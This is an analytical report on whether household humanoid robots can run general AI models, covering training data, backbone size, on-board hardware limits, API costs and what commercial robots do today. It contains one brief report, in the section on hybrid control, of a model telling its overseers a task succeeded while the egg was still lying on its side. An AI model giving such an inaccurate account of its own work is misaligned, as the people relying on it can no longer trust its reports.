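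Figure's test covered thirty homes, ten times as many as the π0.5 test, and counted only finished tasks, which is a stricter standard than giving partial credit. The comparison with the 8% system suggests that pretraining caused the higher success rate. However, these are the manufacturer's figures, reported second-hand. Fox doesn't give the number of attempts, and Figure chose the homes and the three chores. If the 56% figure is accurate, an owner would still have to finish or redo nearly half of the jobs.

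### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. There is no comparable collection of recorded robot movements. Recording a movement requires a robot, someone to operate it and usually someone to reset the scene afterwards.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap". The figure is roughly how long one person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years to finish.

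Goldberg's measure of 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. LingBot-VLA trained on some 20,000 hours of teleoperated movement from nine types of robot, or a little over two years. Its successor, described in *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 50,000 hours of robot data from 20 types of robot and 10,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. The team had started with about 90,000 hours of robot data but discarded jerky, motionless or badly synchronised recordings. The remaining 50,000 hours are less than six years, so Goldberg's figure is still about 17,500 times larger.

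This measure is crude, though, because an hour of robot recording contains several video streams and the position of every joint, while an hour of reading is about 14,000 words. A robot policy also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data, since the model it is built on has already learned what a mug is. The comparison would fairly predict how much data is required only if movement were as hard to learn as language and nothing carried over from one to the other. π0.5 cleaned unfamiliar rooms after training on 400 hours of directly relevant data, which suggests that something does carry over.

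LingBot-VLA's success rate on later tasks rose steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. It is still unclear where the next several million hours of data could come from.

### Simulation, human video and fleets

Movement data is easy to generate in simulation. Kadam and Parsa list one model with 780,000 simulated trajectories and another with 7.2 million. But simulators simplify contact and friction, and success in them can be misleading. LingBot-VLA reached 86.68% in the randomised scenes of a simulated benchmark, about five times its success rate on the 100 real tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap isn't a direct measure of the loss from simulation to reality, but it suggests that a high simulated score alone is weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a kitchen.

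Video of people is the most plentiful alternative to paying operators to control robots, because people move all day anyway. To turn such video into training data for the second LingBot model, software first removed clips that didn't clearly show people handling objects. It then worked out how the camera had moved, estimated the position of the hands in each frame and expressed their path relative to the camera, so that it resembled the path of a robot's gripper. About half of the 20,000 hours of video passed the filtering and quality checks. The remaining video shows where the hands went but doesn't directly measure how hard they pressed, and a human hand can do things that a two-jawed gripper can't. Hand-held recording devices reduce this mismatch, because people can use them to collect demonstrations in a form that suits robots.

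Figure relies heavily on human recordings. The company says more than 90,000 people contribute to its dataset, Index, each week, together adding about 35 minutes of activity every second. That comes to some 50,000 hours a day, or about four hours a week from each contributor. Index would thus gain as many hours in a day as there are in all the robot data for the second LingBot model. At a constant rate, it would still need almost 48 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings, which is one reason it matters so much whether the claim that movement needs as much data as text is true. Figure says performance improved consistently as it added Index data, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge how long that will continue.

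Robots can also produce training data by recording their own work. π0.7 did significantly worse on difficult tasks when Ai and colleagues removed from its training data the attempts that earlier models had made on their own. Kadam and Parsa describe a related method, RECAP, which estimates how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out and trains the model to prefer the better ones. On its hardest task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

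A fleet of 100,000 robots, each working eight hours a day, would record 100,000 years of movement in about three years. But someone would first have to sell or place that many robots, and the robots would already have to be good enough to use. The data would also lack variety if the fleet mostly did one task, such as folding towels. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data, the model's success on short unfamiliar tasks fell much further than when they removed a random fifth. Hours alone are therefore a poor measure of progress, and a smaller fleet doing more varied work might produce more useful data.

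### Larger backbones

If a backbone's general knowledge can replace some robot data, a bigger backbone should help more. Most VLAs have backbones of only a few billion parameters. Yu and colleagues, some of whom work for Galbot, attached an action head to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model with 552 billion parameters that also accepts images. They trained only the head and its connections to the model. For comparison, they trained the same kind of head on the same demonstrations with backbones of 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

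The 32-billion-parameter backbone needed much less robot data than the 2-billion one. On one set of tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, it succeeded in 87.8% of attempts after ten demonstrations per task, while the smaller backbone reached 85.6% after 50. With five demonstrations per task, the larger backbone scored 77.4% and the smaller one 39.4%. The advantage shrank with more demonstrations, and with 50 per task the two did equally well on these tasks.

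Yu and colleagues then changed the objects and surroundings without retraining the models. The large backbone succeeded in 45.1% of attempts, against at most 31.3% for the smaller ones. Before the changes, the large backbone had succeeded in more than 96% of attempts on the same sets of tasks, so models with high benchmark scores can still fail often when conditions change.

Size may not fully explain the lead of DeepSeek's model. Among the smaller backbones, the best under changed conditions had 8 billion parameters, and one with 32 billion did worst. DeepSeek's model also differs in design and pretraining, and it received more image and text tokens for each observation. In simulated tasks with two multi-fingered hands, where precision matters more, its lead was only about two to four percentage points. The results are good evidence that this particular model helps, but weaker evidence that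 doubling a backbone's size will reliably improve a robot.

In the one task on a real robot, the right arm picks up a phone charger and passes it to the left arm, which plugs it into a power strip. Most demonstrations started with the charger near the same position. The middle row in the table uses the backbone from π0.5, which is small but had already been trained on large amounts of robot data.

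| Backbone | Usual layout | Charger or power strip moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| 552 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |

With so few attempts, only the difference between nine and four successes is large enough to merit much attention, and even that could be due to chance. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least as large about 6% of the time. The large backbone and π0.5 differ by a single attempt in each column, so on this task a small model with robot data did about as well as a very large backbone without it. Yu and colleagues did not test a large backbone with robot data, which might work better than either.

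The large backbone finished its successful runs faster than the others, mainly because it aligned the plug more quickly. It also needed no emergency stops, while the 2-billion-parameter version needed several. But none of the three worked well when the layout changed, as it would in any home where no training data had been recorded. Moving the charger or the power strip cut the best policy's success rate from nine in ten to about one in two.

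## Could a general-purpose model run on the robot's own computer?

The 552-billion-parameter backbone in Yu and colleagues' tests took 216 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movement, but it needed four data-centre processors, which a household robot could not carry. The size of the robot's body and battery limits how large a model its own computer can hold, how fast the model can answer and how much heat the robot can shed.

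### Memory

A model's parameters normally have to be in memory while it runs, and their size is easy to estimate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually release models with 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, but they can often round the parameters to 4 bits (half a byte) with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, the 552-billion-parameter model takes up 552 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 276 gigabytes (GB). A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. Both models need more memory for the images and text of the current task, and the robot's other software needs memory too.

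NVIDIA's Jetson modules are a good guide to what a robot's own computer can do, since the robot makers 1X, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics all build on the latest generation, Jetson Thor. The table shows three Thor modules and an older one, the AGX Orin. The T4000's specifications come from CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025), and the others come from NVIDIA. The prices are for orders of at least 1,000 modules and come from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* (July 2026).

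| Module | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | $2,999 |
| T3000 (due early 2027) | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | about half the T5000's | not known |
| T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–75 W | $2,999 |
| T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $4,999 |

At 4 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model fits in each of the four modules, but the 552-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in any of them. The T5000 could hold at most 256 billion parameters, and fewer in practice.

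Memory has also become more expensive. The T5000 cost $2,999 before the July price rise, and the T4000 cost $1,999. NVIDIA gave no reason for the increase, but industry observers blamed the price of memory chips. Connect Tech, which builds computers around Jetson modules, says memory prices rose 50 to 55% in one quarter of 2026. This explanation is plausible because the older Orin now costs as much as the far more powerful T4000, which has the same amount of memory.

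Robot makers have responded by using less memory. NVIDIA reports that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots trimmed their software by up to 15 GB to move from a 64 GB Orin to a 32 GB one. NVIDIA is marketing the T3000 partly as a way to save money on memory. If this continues, the typical robot of the next few years may have much less memory than the largest module allows. The memory is built into the module (CNews, *Polywell выводит Nvidia Jetson Thor на рынок физического ИИ и робототехники*, 2026), so an owner can't add more later. Any model the manufacturer sends as an update would have to fit the computer that came with the robot.

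### Bandwidth and the speed of answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the parameters from memory again, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the calculations. The memory bandwidth, meaning the amount of data the processor can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

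A Thor module can read 273 GB from memory each second. The 32-billion-parameter model reads 16 GB per token, so it can write at most about 17 tokens a second on Thor, and a 500-token plan would take at least 29 seconds. If the 552-billion-parameter model fitted in memory and had to read all its parameters for each token, it would write about one token a second and need more than eight minutes for the same plan. These figures are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's advertised claim that Thor can run "the largest reasoning models locally in real time".

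The three Thor modules all have the same bandwidth, so buying a T5000 instead of a T3000 allows a bigger model but doesn't raise this limit for a given model. A data centre also has the advantage of serving many users at once, reading the parameters once for the whole group, while a robot's computer reads them for one robot.

Producing movement is less demanding than writing text. The policies in Yu and colleagues' tests use the backbone only once for each chunk of movement and write out no reasoning. Reading 16 GB once takes about 59 milliseconds on a Thor module. The calculations and the action head take additional time, but a chunk can cover half a second of movement or more. On a data-centre H200 processor, enlarging the backbone from 2 to 32 billion parameters added only about 26 milliseconds per chunk, because the action head took about 70 milliseconds in either case. A Thor module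 would be slower, since an H200 reads memory nearly 18 times as fast. A policy of this size still looks feasible on board, although the same computer would struggle to write a page of reasoning before each movement.

### Power and heat

A humanoid that works for five hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would use an average of 400 watts. A T5000 at its full 130 watts would account for about a third of this. If the computer used only 40 watts, the battery would last almost six and a half hours.

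Four H200 processors can draw up to 700 watts each, or 2,800 watts together. At that rate, they would empty the battery in 43 minutes even if the robot stood still. Nearly all of that power would turn into heat inside a closed body, next to the battery and the motors. Server rooms remove this heat with powerful fans or liquid cooling, but a robot that has to work quietly beside people has much less room for either. Better batteries would let the robot run longer, but they wouldn't make the heat easier to remove.

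### Ways to shrink a model

One way to fit a more capable model on the same computer is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and picks a scale for each group. If the 16 values for a group run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.237 is stored as 0.2. Each error is small, and most have little effect on the answer, but rounding too coarsely damages the model. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory the model needs to about a quarter and raises its maximum speed about fourfold. Going much below 4 bits is harder, so this gain mostly can't be repeated.

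Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model has to complete the sentence "the dirty mug goes in the" and gives "dishwasher" a probability of 70%, "sink" 25% and "fridge" almost nothing. The small model is trained to match all these probabilities, so it learns that the sink is a reasonable second choice, whereas ordinary training would show it only one correct word. This makes each example more informative, but a small model still has less capacity, and it may lose the rare knowledge that an unusual chore requires.

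A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, in each layer. For every token, a component called a router picks a few experts to run. DeepSeek's 552-billion-parameter model works this way, which helps explain why its latency in Yu and colleagues' tests was only 1.9 times that of a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The computer reads less of the model from memory for each token, but it must still store every expert because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

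Models that use only some of their parameters for each token suit a computer like the T5000, which has a lot of memory relative to its bandwidth. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it would fill 100 GB of memory, but the computer would read only 5 GB per token, so it could generate at most about 55 tokens a second. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would generate fewer than three.

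### Models that already run on-board

In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its robot model that needs no network connection. The company recommended its larger model to developers who wanted the best results on unfamiliar tasks and complex instructions. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced Cosmos 3 Edge, a model with 4 billion parameters for the Thor modules. It interprets what a robot sees, predicts what will happen next and generates actions. NVIDIA says developers can adapt it to a particular robot in about a day, but the announcement includes no success rates.

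Many VLAs are also small enough to run on the robot's own computer. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, with roughly 5 billion parameters in its backbone and action head, would take up about 10 GB even at 16 bits per parameter. Running a learned policy on board is therefore not unusual. It is less clear whether such a model is general enough to satisfy the on-board reading of the question.

Yu and colleagues' kitchen tests give some idea of how much performance is lost with a small backbone. They trained policies on simulated kitchen tasks and tested them in kitchens that differed from those in the training data. With 30 demonstrations per task, backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters succeeded in 22–26% of attempts, and the 552-billion-parameter model in 31%. With 100 demonstrations, the smaller backbones reached 43–46% and the large one 55%. The backbones of 2 and 32 billion parameters did about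 equally well, so a manufacturer would have gained almost nothing here by paying for the memory to hold the larger one, at least with this method, which left the backbone unchanged during training.

These tests measure movement after training on the same kinds of task. They don't test whether a small model can work out how to do an unfamiliar job, explain why it got stuck or follow a complicated request. A frontier model is likely to have its biggest advantage in these abilities.

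### How far small models lag the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) small enough for a single gaming graphics card match the frontier, meaning the best models of the time, within a year. A copy of Epoch's findings on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090 card, which can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch had earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size lag the frontier by 5 to 22 months.

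At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters needs 20 GB of memory, so it would also fit in a T3000. It would run much more slowly there than on an RTX 5090, which has about six and a half times the memory bandwidth of a Thor module but can draw 575 watts.

The lag in ordinary use is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, and even without such tuning, good scores don't guarantee good work. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch's list of its publications, it gave six models some of its own real tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees, including the two that led its capability index. The consumer-hardware figures also rest on tests of knowledge, reasoning and chat, which don't include moving a robot arm from camera images. GPT-5.5 almost wholly lacked that ability, so small models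 may gain it later than the abilities tested.

Some models have shrunk even further. Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that it matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier, on the coding test HumanEval. He estimates that Gemma has 450 times fewer parameters, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size. One short coding test is also weak evidence that Gemma matches GPT-4o on other tasks.

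### When today's frontier might fit in a robot

If Epoch's lag applies here, a model that matches GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores should fit on a robot's computer during 2027. That is probably too early, for the reasons above, and two rougher calculations give later dates.

One estimate is based on training efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. A common rule for efficient training is that the number of parameters should grow with the square root of the computation. If the rule also holds in reverse, the size needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. Going from 552 billion parameters to 32 billion would then take a little over three years. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size. If it has 5 trillion parameters, reaching 32 billion would take about five and a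 half years, until 2032. Developers can make models smaller than this rule predicts by training them for longer than is efficient, or by distilling larger ones.

The other calculation assumes that models don't shrink. Memory doubled from 64 GB in the AGX Orin to 128 GB in the T5000 in about three years. At that pace, a robot computer with 512 GB, enough for DeepSeek's model and its working data, would arrive around 2031. Bandwidth rose by only a third over the same period, so the model would have to read only a small share of its parameters for each token. The recent jump in memory prices could also delay this computer or keep it out of cheaper robots.

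If manufacturers need another year or so to design the computer into a product, a reasonable guess is that robots on sale could run something as capable as GPT-6 Astra between 2028 and 2033. This assumes that models keep getting more efficient at something like the recent rate, that smaller models can retain visual and spatial skills about as well as exam skills, and that somebody offers a suitable model to robot makers. The second assumption is the weakest. But even if the guess is ten years too early, the on-board model would arrive well before the 2050s.

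An on-board Astra would not be enough for the strong reading, since Astra is still clumsy. Connected models would also have improved by then. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model one year behind the best would trail it by more than the ten points between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025. As long as this gap lasts, a manufacturer that wants the most capable model will have a reason to use a data centre.

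### Delays, outages and privacy on a connection

A connected robot avoids the limits on memory and power, but every command has to wait for the network as well as the model. When Yu and colleagues ran their policies on a real robot, the median round trip for a chunk was 384 milliseconds with the 552-billion-parameter backbone and 311 milliseconds with the 2-billion-parameter one. Both times were 170 to 200 milliseconds longer than in the simulated kitchen. Some of the extra time probably came from the connection and the handling of camera images, though the tasks differed too. The trip seems to have added more delay than the larger backbone did.

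Buffering can hide much of the delay. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulated tests, the controller kept following the commands it already had while the model prepared new ones. This keeps the movement smooth, but the robot still acts on an old image. A glass that slides off a worktop falls about 70 centimetres in 384 milliseconds, so a robot that depended on the connection to react would not start reaching until the glass was near the floor. GPT-6 Astra's calls averaged 40 seconds in the walking test, so the network delay hardly matters by comparison.

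Outages are a more basic problem. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and some of those outages will come while the robot is carrying something hot or standing on a staircase. The robot therefore needs to be able to put things down and stop safely using only its own computer.

The model's provider can also withdraw it. OpenAI's *Flagship models* says that customers can use models they have fine-tuned only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A robot may outlast the model it shipped with. Its manufacturer would then have to test the replacement on every version of the body, or the robot might get worse at a familiar chore. An on-board model keeps working as long as the hardware does, even if the manufacturer closes.

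Privacy is another reason to run the model on board. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, Astra received three new camera images at every turn, and in a home these would show bedrooms, letters and children. A robot could blur faces or send only a written description of the scene, but this would also remove details that the model might need. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for local models, argues that they offer better privacy and lower latency. The privacy advantage holds generally, but the latency advantage does not. A robot that generates 17 tokens a second may well take longer to produce a plan than a data centre would, even including the network delay.

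### What a connected task costs

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* lists the tokens used in its RoboDojo tests by type, so their cost can be calculated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives prices per million tokens of $10 for new input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input, which the model has already processed on an earlier turn. The table applies these prices to the 50 attempts under direct control and the 50 under hybrid control.

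| | Direct control | Hybrid control |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,107.3 million tokens: $1,107 | 607.6 million tokens: $608 |
| New input | 22.91 million tokens: $229 | 15.90 million tokens: $159 |
| Output | 2.09 million tokens: $105 | 1.31 million tokens: $66 |
| Total | $1,441 | $832 |
| Cost per attempt | $28.82 | $16.64 |
| Cost per success | $110.84 | $34.67 |

The real cost may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI charges extra for storing material in its cache and doubles its input prices for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. About three quarters of the direct-control cost comes from rereading the history of the attempt. Software that kept a shorter history might therefore save a lot of money, but it might also make the robot less successful, since Wang and colleagues found that access to the full visual history helped.

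At $28.82 a task, a household that gave its robot 20 tasks a day would spend $576 a day. Nine days of that spending would buy a T5000 module, although the module couldn't run Astra. Few people would pay this much to have their dishes moved, especially since most of the direct attempts failed. OpenAI also sells a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, at one fifth of Astra's prices. A task that used the same number of tokens would cost $5.76 with Sol, but these tests didn't include Sol, so they don't show how often it would succeed.

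*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the cost of robot control fell at that rate for three years, the household's bill would drop to between $0.58 and $4.61 a day, or roughly $210 to $1,680 a year. But the estimate comes from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and no comparable series exists for robots. The paper also stresses that much of the progress at the frontier has come from using more expensive models. An owner content with Astra's level of ability would probably save a great deal, but one who always wanted the newest model might save little.

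### A fast policy on-board and a slow model elsewhere

NVIDIA, like Figure, separates a humanoid's fast control from its slower reasoning, so a manufacturer can run the control on the robot and the reasoning in a data centre.

In such a robot, the on-board computer handles balance and runs a policy that can do common chores. It sends images to the general model when a new request arrives, the policy fails repeatedly or a result needs checking. The general model replies with a new goal or a correction. A 40-second wait is tolerable when the robot is standing in front of an unfamiliar dishwasher, and the robot may be able to clear the table in the meantime.

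The saving depends on how often the robot calls Astra. The hybrid system in the table was expensive because Astra reviewed the policy's proposals before they ran. If a robot instead called Astra five times during a chore, with 20,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 tokens of output per call, each call would cost $0.25 and the chore $1.25. With GPT-6 Sol, the chore would cost $0.25.

Fewer calls also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. The robot has to detect when to call the general model, and a policy's confidence can stay high even when it is handling the wrong object. Calling the general model doesn't guarantee a correct check either. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, the robot had to stand an egg upright, and Astra reported success while the egg was still lying on its side.

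A robot set up this way can handle an outage better than a fully connected one. In the same team's tests with multi-fingered hands, the system switched to the learned policy alone when Astra's budget of tokens or reviews ran out. The policy scored clearly lower by itself than with Astra's help, so a robot that lost its connection might get noticeably worse at familiar jobs but keep working. Its performance would drop more on unfamiliar jobs, for which the policy has little relevant training.

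A robot built this way satisfies the connected reading but not the on-board one, and could one day satisfy the strong one. A manufacturer could bring it closer to satisfying the on-board reading by adding a model of about 30 billion parameters to the robot's computer, as a slower, less capable backup for when the network fails.

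## What can robots on sale do today, and does the body or the software hold them back?

A robot with enough computing power still needs hands, legs and a battery good enough for housework. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed what robots could do without human control. They drew on published demonstrations, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists. They rated each task by the best robot of any shape, so a rating might reflect what a wheeled robot or a fixed arm could do, rather than a humanoid.

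### Epoch AI's ratings of household tasks

Each task received one of five ratings:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
2. Significant limits in lab: individual skills work, but only under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
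4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

None of the six household tasks got beyond the third rating.

| Task | Rating | What robots had shown | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
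| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Putting things away and making beds in unfamiliar homes | Regular success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading a dishwasher, wiping surfaces, washing a pan | One robot that does the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carrying a bag outside, dropping it in a bin | Lifting the bag out of its bin and closing it |
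| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Picking up a can and pouring | Accurate pouring, unfamiliar plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, sandwiches, an omelette | A pasta dish or salad, learning new recipes |

Robots did best at laundry and tidying, where they had done most of the work fairly reliably and in places that were new to them. For example, a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% were of acceptable quality. Towels are easier to fold than a family's laundry, though, because they are all much the same shape.

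Cooking is harder than laundry partly because a robot can refold a shirt but can't fix overcooked pasta. Even in the best cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. The ratings also differ partly because of how the tasks were defined. To pass the cooking task, a robot would have to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. The laundry task left out anything that needed unbuttoning first and allowed the robot ten times as long as a person.

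Household robots were usually two to ten times slower than people, and one took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can spend half an hour on the laundry while its owner does something else. They give more weight to the difficulty of transferring skills to new tasks and settings. In most demonstrations, developers had fine-tuned the robot for one task in one setting. Even the robots that worked in new homes had not been shown to handle an unfamiliar appliance, dried food on a plate or a dishwasher that was already nearly full.

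Warehouses avoid much of this difficulty because their owners can arrange the building around the robot. Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility was the only handling task to reach "production deployment", with a reliability above 99%. At home, success depends much more on the task. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. That average can be accurate even though robots already do a few chores well, such as folding towels.

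### Robots that people can order or hire

The American company 1X has been taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home, since October 2025. When The Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task, according to Fortune (2025). 1X has been open about this. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* says the first owners' robots will do only basic chores on their own, and cooking will be blocked entirely. For an unfamiliar job, the owner books a remote "expert" to control the robot, and 1X uses the session to train its model.

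1X's videos show NEO carrying a mug to the kitchen and watering a plant by itself, but to Rivière and Denain, NEO did not appear autonomous in the watering demonstration they reviewed. 1X says deliveries will start in the United States in 2026 and in other countries from 2027. These are plans, not evidence that NEO is working in many homes, as Market Business News notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

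Figure's customer BMW says that the Figure 02 humanoid helped build more than 30,000 cars during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina in 2025. The robot moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds, and positioned them for welding. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the pilot and improved the factory's 5G coverage. The work was useful, but it was one narrow job in a prepared space. The next project is more varied. According to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, BMW wants Figure 03 to take parts that arrive jumbled and arrange them on carts in assembly order.

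In May 2026, Figure also streamed about 200 hours of Figure 03 robots sorting parcels. The company put the total at 249,560 parcels, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*. A live stream is harder to edit than a promotional video, but viewers can't tell whether anybody off camera was helping. For homes, the main evidence is still the company's own test of Helix 2.5, which had a 56% completion rate. Market Business News adds that the robots had practised the same kinds of task elsewhere. It gives a figure of 9% for the system without the human recordings, while Fox gave 8%.

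Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is not yet on sale. In October, the company announced that it had built its first "production-quality" robots in Fremont, California (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production*, 2026), but it gave neither the number built nor a price (Tesla Mag, *Optimus*). Elon Musk expects to supply other companies around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). By early December, he was giving about the same date for large-scale production (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

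There is little public evidence of what Optimus can do alone. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the robots poured drinks and chatted with guests, but remote operators did part of the work, which Musk didn't mention on stage. In October 2026, he promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect data, which suggests that the software is still some way from finished.

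Humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree are easier to buy, but most of them don't do chores. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* described them in 2025 as mainly tools for research and demonstrations. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports a similar pattern in the wider market, citing the research firm Counterpoint's finding that more than six in ten of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 were bought for shows, research or gathering data. When another Chinese company, MindOn, programmed a Unitree G1 to water plants, the robot poured some of the water on the leaves and the floor. A buyer of such a robot gets a capable body but has to find most of the household skills elsewhere. That would be enough for the connected reading, but of little use to a family that wants help with chores.

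People in San Francisco can also hire a humanoid robot from Tau Robotics to clean their homes while technicians in headsets supervise it remotely. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, but people mostly tell them where to vacuum. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the robots need more help to make beds and fold laundry. For these tasks, a pilot performs the movements and the robot copies them. Tau says its robots can already vacuum and mop without human help. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November, and it hopes to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

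### What happens when a person drives the robot

Remote operators also make it possible to tell whether a robot's body or its software is the limit. If a skilled person can do a chore by controlling the robot, the body is good enough for that chore, and the software keeps the robot from doing it alone. If the person can't, a better AI in the same body may not help.

Any skill that a policy learned from teleoperation has passed this test, because somebody first had to do the task through the robot. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids, including opening doors, spreading peanut butter and using a key. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. By Holson's account, an operator performs a task hundreds of times through the robot, and the company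 then trains a model on the recordings. Rivière and Denain put the model's average success rate on these tasks at around 52%. The operators must have succeeded often enough to provide the demonstrations, so much of the failure probably comes from the software.

Tests in homes suggest the same. No robot in Epoch AI's review had taken out the rubbish entirely by itself, but this is listed among the chores that Tau's robots do under supervision. In an early press test, an operator wearing a headset got NEO to fetch a bottle of water, fold a garment and close a dishwasher. The bottle took over a minute, the garment took two minutes, and the robot nearly fell over at the dishwasher. NEO's body can therefore do these jobs, but not well. Better AI might not remove all of the slowness, because a person was already making the decisions and some of the delay comes from the body or the awkwardness of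 working through a headset.

MIT Technology Review's reporter booked two visits from Tau. On the first, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled several times and left before the hour was up. Tau said the robot stalled because heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment, which would mean that neither the robot's body nor its AI was at fault. The second visit went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

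Failures like these are harder to interpret than successes. A tap may be left dripping because the hand is too weak or clumsy, or because the operator can't feel when the tap is shut. The trouble on the stairs is also ambiguous. Tau's chief executive says the robot "doesn't know how to walk upstairs", which sounds like a software problem. Even an operator's success shows only the least the body can do. With the unfamiliar industrial arms in the π0.7 experiment, the learned policy folded shirts about as well as experienced operators did on their first attempts, and a future policy might do better.

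The test suggests that software is the main obstacle to doing most of these chores once. It doesn't show whether the body would still work after a year of them, or whether a robot could do them without a sense of touch when no person is there to compensate.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argued in September 2025 that humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos of people. People constantly adjust their grip to the pressure and slipping they feel. Video doesn't record what they feel, and a robot hand with little sense of touch couldn't make the same adjustments anyway. Brooks thought profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

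Other roboticists share parts of this view. Ken Goldberg says pictures of people at work don't reveal their detailed motions, and that getting from two dimensions to three is very hard. Ludovic Righetti of New York University says the best robot hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand. Some everyday tasks depend on this sensitivity, such as finding a particular shirt in a crammed gym bag, where a camera can't see.

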